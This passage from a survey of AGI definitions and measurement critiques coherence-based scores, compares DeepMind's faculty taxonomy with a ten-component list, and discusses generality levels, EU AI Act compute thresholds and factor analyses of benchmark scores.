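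*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent. These figures are based on the first version of the definition, in which GPT-5 scored 58 per cent. The same calculation on the revised scores gives GPT-5 about 23 per cent.

Fourati replaces any score below one in a million with one in a million to avoid zeros, and describes this floor as too small to affect the results. But it raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16 per cent, and a floor of one in a thousand would raise it to about 31 per cent. The final measure is less sensitive to the floor. On the revised scores, it would be about 22 per cent if zeros were left unchanged.

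A bigger problem is that a single test can change the coherence score so much. If GPT-5 passed only the story test described above, it would get 1 point out of 10 for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 58 per cent, but its coherence score would rise from about 23 to about 48 per cent. Passing one test worth one point shouldn't double a measure of generality. The measure also gives the same score, about 38 per cent, to a system with full marks on nine components and none for memory storage as to a system that gets 38 per cent on everything. It's hard to believe that these two systems are equally useful or general.

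Fourati argues that the lower figures are more valid because they resemble results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored 10 or 18 per cent, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier edition of the abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on another benchmark. But 24 per cent on one scale and 18 per cent on another measure different quantities, and the scores would not have been similar if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

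How far one ability can make up for another depends on the work. A personal assistant needs to remember what happened last week, but a translator of single documents doesn't. No value of p suits both jobs, so the ten separate scores are more informative than any total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting them.

### Google DeepMind's taxonomy

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw more widely on psychology and neuroscience, including brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

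- perception, taking in information from the senses or from text
- generation, producing text, speech and actions
- attention, focusing on what matters
- learning, acquiring knowledge and skills
- memory, keeping and retrieving information
- reasoning, drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between ways of thinking

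Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and colleagues' protocol has three stages. Testers first run the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and should vary in difficulty and format. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Finally, testers work out what percentage of this sample the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile with no overall average, which avoids the problem of the zero.

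They suggest that a score below the human median on any faculty in a profile signals a weakness that will probably matter in some real settings, and that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half that the system beats at memory may not be the same half it beats at reasoning. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median on all ten. Human abilities correlate, so the real share would be larger, though still well short of half.

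The published profiles are of imaginary systems, because many of the tests don't exist yet. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five of the ten faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Where the two lists differ

The table matches each component of the 2025 list with its nearest equivalents in DeepMind's.

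| 2025 list | Nearest DeepMind faculties | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | DeepMind adds specialist fields such as law and medicine |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | DeepMind adds computer code |
| Mathematics | Reasoning, problem solving | No separate entry at DeepMind |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition | DeepMind divides it among four faculties |
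| Working memory | Executive functions | The 2025 list tests text, sound and images separately |
| Memory storage | Learning, memory | DeepMind separates acquiring information from keeping it |
| Memory retrieval | Memory, metacognition | DeepMind adds judging one's own confidence |
| Visual processing | Perception | DeepMind leaves out making images |
| Auditory processing | Perception, generation | The 2025 list adds musical judgement |
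| Speed | None | DeepMind would measure it across all faculties |

The 2025 list has no separate entry for attention and little on metacognition. A card-sorting test, which measures whether a model switches to a new rule when the old one stops working, is worth only one point. *Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes Claude Code's failure in a chess endgame to a lack of flexibility and metacognition. A model could therefore score very highly on this list and still fail in the same way.

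Social ability is another gap. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their tests already include it, since they cover common-sense empathy, recognising emotions in faces and working out what others believe. These are all ways of understanding people, while DeepMind also lists ways of dealing with them, such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. The omission probably comes from CHC theory. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) matched its own scale of AI autonomy with CHC abilities and found no direct CHC equivalent for sociality.

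DeepMind leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and creativity because it is hard to separate from intelligent behaviour in general. Making images earns up to 2 points on the 2025 list, and making short videos earns a third point, but Burnell and colleagues treat image generation as something that AI systems can do and humans can't. They also leave out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of why propensities matter. The writer had a language model make a change, then asked whether the change was a good idea, and the model's answer amounted to "absolutely not". A person with that opinion would usually have said so before making the change, yet neither list includes an ability that the model clearly lacked.

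The way a list divides abilities also affects the total score. Three of the 2025 list's ten components are knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where GPT-5 is strongest. Merging these three into one and weighting the resulting eight components equally would lower GPT-5's score from 57 per cent to 47, without any change in what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

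The lists also differ on tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools in their memory tests, and regard searching a database as a workaround that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way, though they concede that if the system can look up answers, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching. An assistant that saves notes between conversations might therefore get no credit for memory under the first approach and a good score under the second.

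### Do human categories fit machines?

A test can measure different things in people and machines. Repeating a row of digits is hard for people because they can hold only a few in mind. A language model has the whole row in its input and can copy it, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how it would manage a long and changing task. Counting the r's in "raspberry" is a reading exercise for children, but a model receives tokens rather than letters, so the test partly measures how its developers split up the text. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that standardising a test for humans ensures a repeatable procedure, but doesn't establish that the test measures the same ability in a machine.

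Another limit of CHC theory is that it is based on differences between people, so it can't be used to identify an ability that everyone has to the same degree. For example, legs matter a great deal for walking, but the number of legs a person has correlates with almost nothing because almost everybody has two. Machines may lack some abilities that healthy adults share so evenly that there was never a need for intelligence tests to measure them.

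*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) goes further and calls using CHC tests on language models a category error. Reddy gave models questions on four broad abilities and had every answer marked twice, once by exact match with the expected answer and once by a second language model that judged whether the answer contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175.

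This is evidence about the marking, not about CHC theory. In Reddy's example, a model asked for the capital of France replies with a full sentence about Paris and is marked wrong because the reply doesn't exactly match the expected answer. A sensible examiner would accept that reply from a person. The overall correlation also hides large differences between abilities. For fluid reasoning alone, it is 0.685.

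The results for learned knowledge are stranger, because every model, including the 2023 version of GPT-4, got 100 per cent on exact matching, while the judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. This is the reverse of the Paris example. Reddy's abstract also reports both near-zero and perfect exact-match scores for the same kind of task. A fault in the marking program would explain these results more simply than an incompatibility between human and machine minds. Reddy calculates that the odds against eight models all getting perfect scores on 50 questions by chance are about 10¹²⁰ to 1, but this treats every answer as a coin toss, so it rules out only random guessing.

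Reddy also presents a "theorem" that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts and side effects of cutting text into tokens, and that it has nothing in common with the human factor. Reddy doesn't specify the function or prove the theorem. The first claim is closer to a definition, and the second doesn't follow from it. We could also call the human factor a function of genes, schooling and health without knowing whether the two factors resemble each other.

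One of Reddy's results supports caution about describing models by IQ. Two standard ways of converting raw marks into an IQ gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores of 121 and 81, a gap too large for either score to be a usable description of the model.

Burnell and colleagues anticipate the objection to using human categories for AI. Their taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. They expect that some human faculties will turn out to be irrelevant to AI and that machines will have abilities not on the list, and they call the taxonomy a starting point. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, because that division may be specific to human brains. Hendrycks and colleagues make a smaller concession by giving fluid reasoning no extra weight. It predicts people's scores on other tests, but the same may not hold for AI.

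I think this reply justifies using the categories as a checklist. If people can remember a conversation from last week and a system can't, the system lacks something that people have, whatever happens inside it. But the reply doesn't justify using the categories to predict behaviour. A low score for planning predicts trouble with long projects only if the planning tests and the projects depend on the same thing in the system. Burnell and colleagues agree that this still needs evidence. That evidence has to come from the systems themselves, either from correlations among models' benchmark scores or from rating how much of each ability a task demands and checking which models succeed.

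## Levels and legal thresholds for calling a system general

A profile of ten separate scores is useful to researchers, but lawmakers need a threshold to decide which models a rule should cover, and so does anyone judging whether a company has built AGI. Researchers have set thresholds by comparing systems with people and by counting kinds of task, while lawmakers have mostly used computing power and the type of content a model produces.

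### The Google DeepMind grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems by both depth and breadth. Depth has six levels and breadth has two. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
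| 0: No AI | None | Calculators | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
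| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The examples of general systems at Level 1 are from 2022 and 2023. The 2025 edition of the paper still lists no general system above that level. It also renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but rated them Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks, such as mathematics and factual accuracy. They don't always apply the standard strictly. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, which is a much easier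 test than beating 90 per cent of those who draw well.

"Most tasks" is the least definite part of the scheme. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and they decline to specify what share a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks, at the 60th percentile on another 25 per cent, and like an unskilled person on the rest. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 80 per cent, the system is only Competent, and if it means 90 per cent, it is Emerging, like the chatbots of 2023.

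The grid is more useful for comparing definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which Morris and colleagues match with Level 4. They think Level 2 probably best matches many other definitions, including Shane Legg's, of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots already were AGI, which fits Level 1. These definitions are up to three levels apart, so people who agree about every test result can still disagree about when AGI arrives.

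### Degrees of breadth

The grid has only two columns for breadth, so a chess program and a fully self-driving car fall in the same one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the two for systems that combine expert-level skills with some ability at general tasks, and gives two medical systems as early examples.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and they propose five levels above zero.

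| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None given |
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive capabilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
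| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

This scale separates AlphaGo from a Waymo car, which has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules. It distinguishes less well between chatbots, because G.3 covers everything from two domains to just under half of them. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only reply in text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also operate a computer, are both at G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference in separate ratings for autonomy, effect on the environment and the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue.

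Domains are as hard to count as tasks. Someone who treats translation, summarising and letter-writing as three domains will give a system a higher count than someone who treats them all as language. The standard of performance also drops along the scale. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, but from G.3 upwards an agent only has to operate successfully, so it could move from G.2 to G.3 by adding mediocre skills.

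Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the scale for regulators. Rules for a specialised agent can come from its own sector, such as road safety. A more general agent may spread risks from one sector to another, or fail in a use nobody anticipated, so it may need rules that apply across sectors. Any scale of levels may be unsuitable for choosing a system for a job. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test*, a University of Cambridge summary of an article in *Science*, describes a proposal to ask instead whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.

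### The European Union's test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies a model as either general-purpose or not, because legal duties depend on the classification. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many other products (quoted in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

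The Act sets no number for "significant" or "wide". In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative test. Under this test, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it, and if it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these outputs because a model that produces them can do many distinct tasks.

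According to the Commission, 10²³ operations is typical for training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that rule, a billion-weight model reaches the 10²³ threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it may still fall outside the law if it lacks significant generality, and a model below the threshold may fall inside if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Two invented models show how this works:

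- Stenographer has 4 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. It turns recorded speech into text and does nothing else. It passes both parts of the test, since it is over the threshold and generates text, but it has a strong case for an exception.
- Pocket has 1 billion weights and 8 trillion training tokens, or about 4.8 × 10²² operations, less than half the threshold. It translates, summarises, answers questions and writes simple programs. It fails the test, but could still count as general-purpose if it does these things competently.

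In both cases the exception may reverse the classification based on the numbers. The decision then depends again on "significant generality", the phrase that the test was supposed to make precise. The test is still useful for the many models far from the threshold, such as a leading chatbot or a small spam filter.

The second part of the Commission's test also excludes some systems. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, but it doesn't meet the test, however much compute its developers used, because it produces molecular structures rather than language, images or video.

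A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a firm could use up to 10²⁴ more to tune it on medical text without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with 10²³ operations would reach the general-purpose threshold. Even if the firm used more than a third, it would have to document only its own changes and new data.

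The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can enforce these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026.

### What compute can and cannot stand in for

Compute has a practical advantage over any test of ability, because a developer can calculate it before training ends. The Act sets a second, higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can happen before training ends.

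Training compute is also a rough guide to how much a model can have learned, since it grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. A model trained with very little compute is unlikely to do many things well, so even a crude threshold excludes most small models.

But the number of operations doesn't show what a system learned from its data. A developer could use 10²⁴ operations to have a program play chess against itself and get only a better chess program. The Commission's requirement about outputs would exclude that program but not Stenographer. The one-third rule has a similar weakness, because it measures the computation used for a modification rather than its effect. A fairly small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as post-training does when it turns a base model into an assistant.

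A fixed threshold also goes out of date. As training methods improve, developers get more ability from each operation, so more models like Pocket will fall below it. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes this necessary. Training compute also doesn't account for what developers add after training. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that access to tools can greatly change what an agent can do, even when the underlying model doesn't change.

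The 10²⁵ threshold concerns depth more than breadth, since the Act presumes that models above it match the most advanced ones. Developers can challenge this presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations for "frontier" models. As Schwab and colleagues point out, a general-purpose model need not be a frontier one, because generality describes the range of tasks a model can do, not how it compares with other models.

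### Definitions in other jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Seventeen of the twenty defined general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI, and together they had 52 definitions.

Just over two-thirds of these definitions list kinds of content and don't mention the capacity to do a variety of tasks. Eighteen define generative AI purely by what it produces and include none of the six features Schwab and colleagues looked for: large scale, variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance and high potential impact. Officials can easily apply a definition based on content, since anyone can see whether a model produces pictures.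 But such a definition would cover a program that draws only company logos and miss a robot controller that had learned a thousand household jobs.

Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold or let an authority designate particular models, but Korea's definitions don't mention variety of tasks. Five of the binding laws and regulations define the class, and fifteen impose duties without defining it. Nearly half of the non-binding documents contain a definition.

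Only the EU's definitions include all six features, but this is weak evidence that the EU defines generality best, because Schwab and colleagues took the features partly from the EU's own Act. This problem affects the finding about variety of tasks less, because any definition of generality would presumably have to mention variety of tasks.

### Whether general systems already exist

According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A narrow program that only traded shares could meet that threshold if it made enough money, so the threshold measures commercial success rather than generality.

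In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that some AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They judge AI as they think we judge people, by accumulating evidence from harder and harder tests. Johnson's account for the University of California describes three tiers. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading language models meet the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few humans reach.

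*Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a reply in *Nature*, objects that tests of behaviour may reward pattern matching rather than true cognition. The objection uses a definition that depends on how a system produces its answers, whereas Morris and colleagues deliberately exclude such requirements and count only what a system can do. The objection matters for predicting what a system will do if pattern matching fails on unfamiliar tasks, which more varied tests of behaviour could reveal.

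The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more narrowly that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The change of term matters because many readers understand AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and a system could be intelligent across many fields without outperforming people at most paid work.

The argument resumed in September 2026, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester thought Huang's claim sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also criticised Marcus for helping to write the ten-component definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and then arguing from ten other requirements, which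 he had set out in a bet. Forrester considers several of those requirements closer to superintelligence.

Astra scored highly on the ARC puzzles, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, did not claim that Astra was AGI. This is consistent with Chollet's definition, since success on one family of puzzles can't show that a system learns efficiently across a whole scope of tasks.

Chen and colleagues rely mainly on a model's best results in several demanding fields. Morris and colleagues require adequate results on most cognitive tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues require them on every component. A model that wins olympiad medals but fails about four in ten everyday office tasks could meet Chen and colleagues' standard and fail the other two. In people, a medal in mathematics is good evidence of ordinary competence elsewhere, because human abilities tend to be correlated. The same inference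 works for AI models only if their abilities are correlated too.

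## Whether one general factor explains benchmark scores

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, often strongly. A model that does well on mathematics questions usually does well on coding and law too. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores and proposed a single cause, general intelligence. Several groups have since extracted a general factor from AI scores, but they disagree about what produces it.

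### How to extract a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This example uses invented scores, in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 |

We first put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then we calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both coding and law, and coding correlates at 0.6 with law.

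Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. In this table, that sum, called the first principal component, is 0.61 × mathematics + 0.56 × coding + 0.56 × law, and it accounts for 82 per cent of the total variance. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, is the difference between coding and law. It shows which of the two a model is better at and accounts for 13 per cent of the variance. A third component accounts for the remaining 4 per cent or so.

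If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For five benchmarks, the share of variance explained is therefore 84 per cent if they correlate at 0.8 and 52 per cent if they correlate at 0.4. With no correlation it is still 20 per cent, because each benchmark contributes a fifth of the variance. The share also falls as benchmarks are added. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 60 per cent for five benchmarks but 51 per cent for forty, so a high share from a few benchmarks is weaker evidence of a general factor than it looks.

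Factor analysis, a related technique, splits each score into a part due to shared factors and a part specific to that benchmark. The specific part includes errors from sources such as badly worded questions. If there is only one factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. A loading of 0.8 means the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in that benchmark's scores.

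Some components appear by chance, so researchers check for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each column separately, which destroys any real correlation, and repeat the calculation thousands of times. They usually keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in 95 per cent of the shuffled tables.

### What researchers have found

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), Ryan Burnell, José Hernández-Orallo and two co-authors published the first study of this kind in 2023. Across 29 language models, the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but the three-factor model fitted the data worse than social scientists usually accept. They had expected a poor fit with so few language models.

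In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed redundant ones, which left 591. They tried to sort the benchmarks into abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The data did fit a general factor that explained about 66 per cent of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

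The general factor is at least as strong in newer data. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance and on which every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Krakauer says the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human testing. Haznitrama and colleagues see their result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure much the same quantity are less informative than they appear.

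Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks (or 15, by another count in the analysis), the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. This counts against treating coding and mathematics as separate abilities, because tests of the same ability should agree noticeably more with each other than with other tests.

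### The component called "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. The second is barely larger than chance would produce, and the rest look like noise.

The second component gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as "Claude", Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. A model with a high value may still be good at mathematics, but it is worse at it than its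 overall level would suggest.

Developers and testers run each model on only some benchmarks, so many scores in the table were missing. Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This may make the first component look stronger than it is, because estimates based on similar models will seldom show that a model is unusual.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids filling the gaps by fitting an equation to the scores that exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model m one capability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

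score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. The estimated capability of GPT-4 is 1.60 and that of GPT-5 is 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the equation predicts 23 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for GPT-5.

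A computer program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix one benchmark's difficulty at zero. They fix its slope for a similar reason. The published index uses a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

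The fit used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can have comparable values even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. On average, the equation accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent for those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the equation fits the scores used to estimate it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

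A better test is whether the capabilities predict something that was not used to estimate them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models to find a formula that converts capability into time horizon, then tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The formula estimates a time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. This is useful evidence that the index measures more than success at exam questions, though capabilities and time horizons both rise with release date, so some agreement was almost guaranteed.

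Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different abilities. One number can't represent such differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

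A single number works even less well when the table of scores includes people. Most people find ARC's abstract puzzles easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse, so no single scale of difficulty can fit both groups. An extension of the index gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks with tools, and older question-answering tests. This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single ability does.

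The four axes are less certain than that improvement suggests. Only 6 per cent of the table contains scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. The extension does establish that the number of factors depends on who takes the tests, because a factor that separates people from models can go undetected in a table that contains only models.

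### Correlations from pooling old and new models

Almost every table in these studies mixes weak models with much stronger ones, and this alone can produce a general factor. For example, if two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, they will still be strongly correlated across all the models if the newer generation averages four standard deviations higher on both.

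If we pool the generations, each score has a variance of 1 from differences within a generation and 4 from the gap between the two averages, which each lie two within-generation standard deviations from the overall mean. The covariance between two scores is also 4, because it comes entirely from the gap, so their correlation is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. The first principal component of five such benchmarks would account for 84 per cent of the variance, even though a model's score on one test does not predict how it compares with others of its generation on another.

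Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would rank those two models the same way. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

Krakauer tries to remove the effect. His main analysis covers 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores. Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeps only how far each model lies above or below the line. The first component still accounts for 77 per cent of the variance in these adjusted scores, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks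 remain positive.

So progress over time doesn't explain the whole factor. The factor could still reflect resources, because models released in the same month may differ greatly in size and in the computing power used to train them. Shared training data can also contribute. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that learns more from that text will know more chemistry and more French, even without an ability that connects the two.

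Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals look at. If a company tunes its models to each of ten well-known tests separately, its scores on all ten will rise together, but this correlation may not extend to a new test. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) tune to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If they do, the index overrates their models.

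### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. To support this, he divides the models into four periods and uses four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
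| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, arrived in the last period. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Krakauer suggests that they introduced a second dimension, which separates depth of search from breadth of recall.

But the 64 per cent comes from only four models. With so few, chance correlations are large, and four unrelated benchmarks would on average give a first component explaining roughly 60 per cent of the variance. Even with seven models, Krakauer's shuffled data reach 64 per cent one time in twenty. He accepts that no significance test is possible for this period and calls the second dimension suggestive. The figure therefore doesn't show that the factor's share fell, and it is only weak evidence that there was a factor.

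The evidence for the earlier decline is better. On the five-benchmark set, the first component drops from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. Both figures easily pass the shuffling test, which shows that a general factor existed in both periods but not that the difference between them is real. No second factor passes in either period. The drop came before reasoning models, so they can't have caused it. Krakauer attributes it to new architectures, the use of tools and special training for coding.

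A more mundane explanation is that the models had become more alike. If differences in one general ability contribute four times as much variance to each score as noise does, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and the first component of four benchmarks accounts for 85 per cent of the variance. If the standard deviation of the models' ability then halves while the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share to about 63 per cent, although a single ability still produces every real difference between the models. Something like this happens when leading models bunch together near the top of an old test, a problem that Krakauer discusses but doesn't rule out as a cause of the decline.

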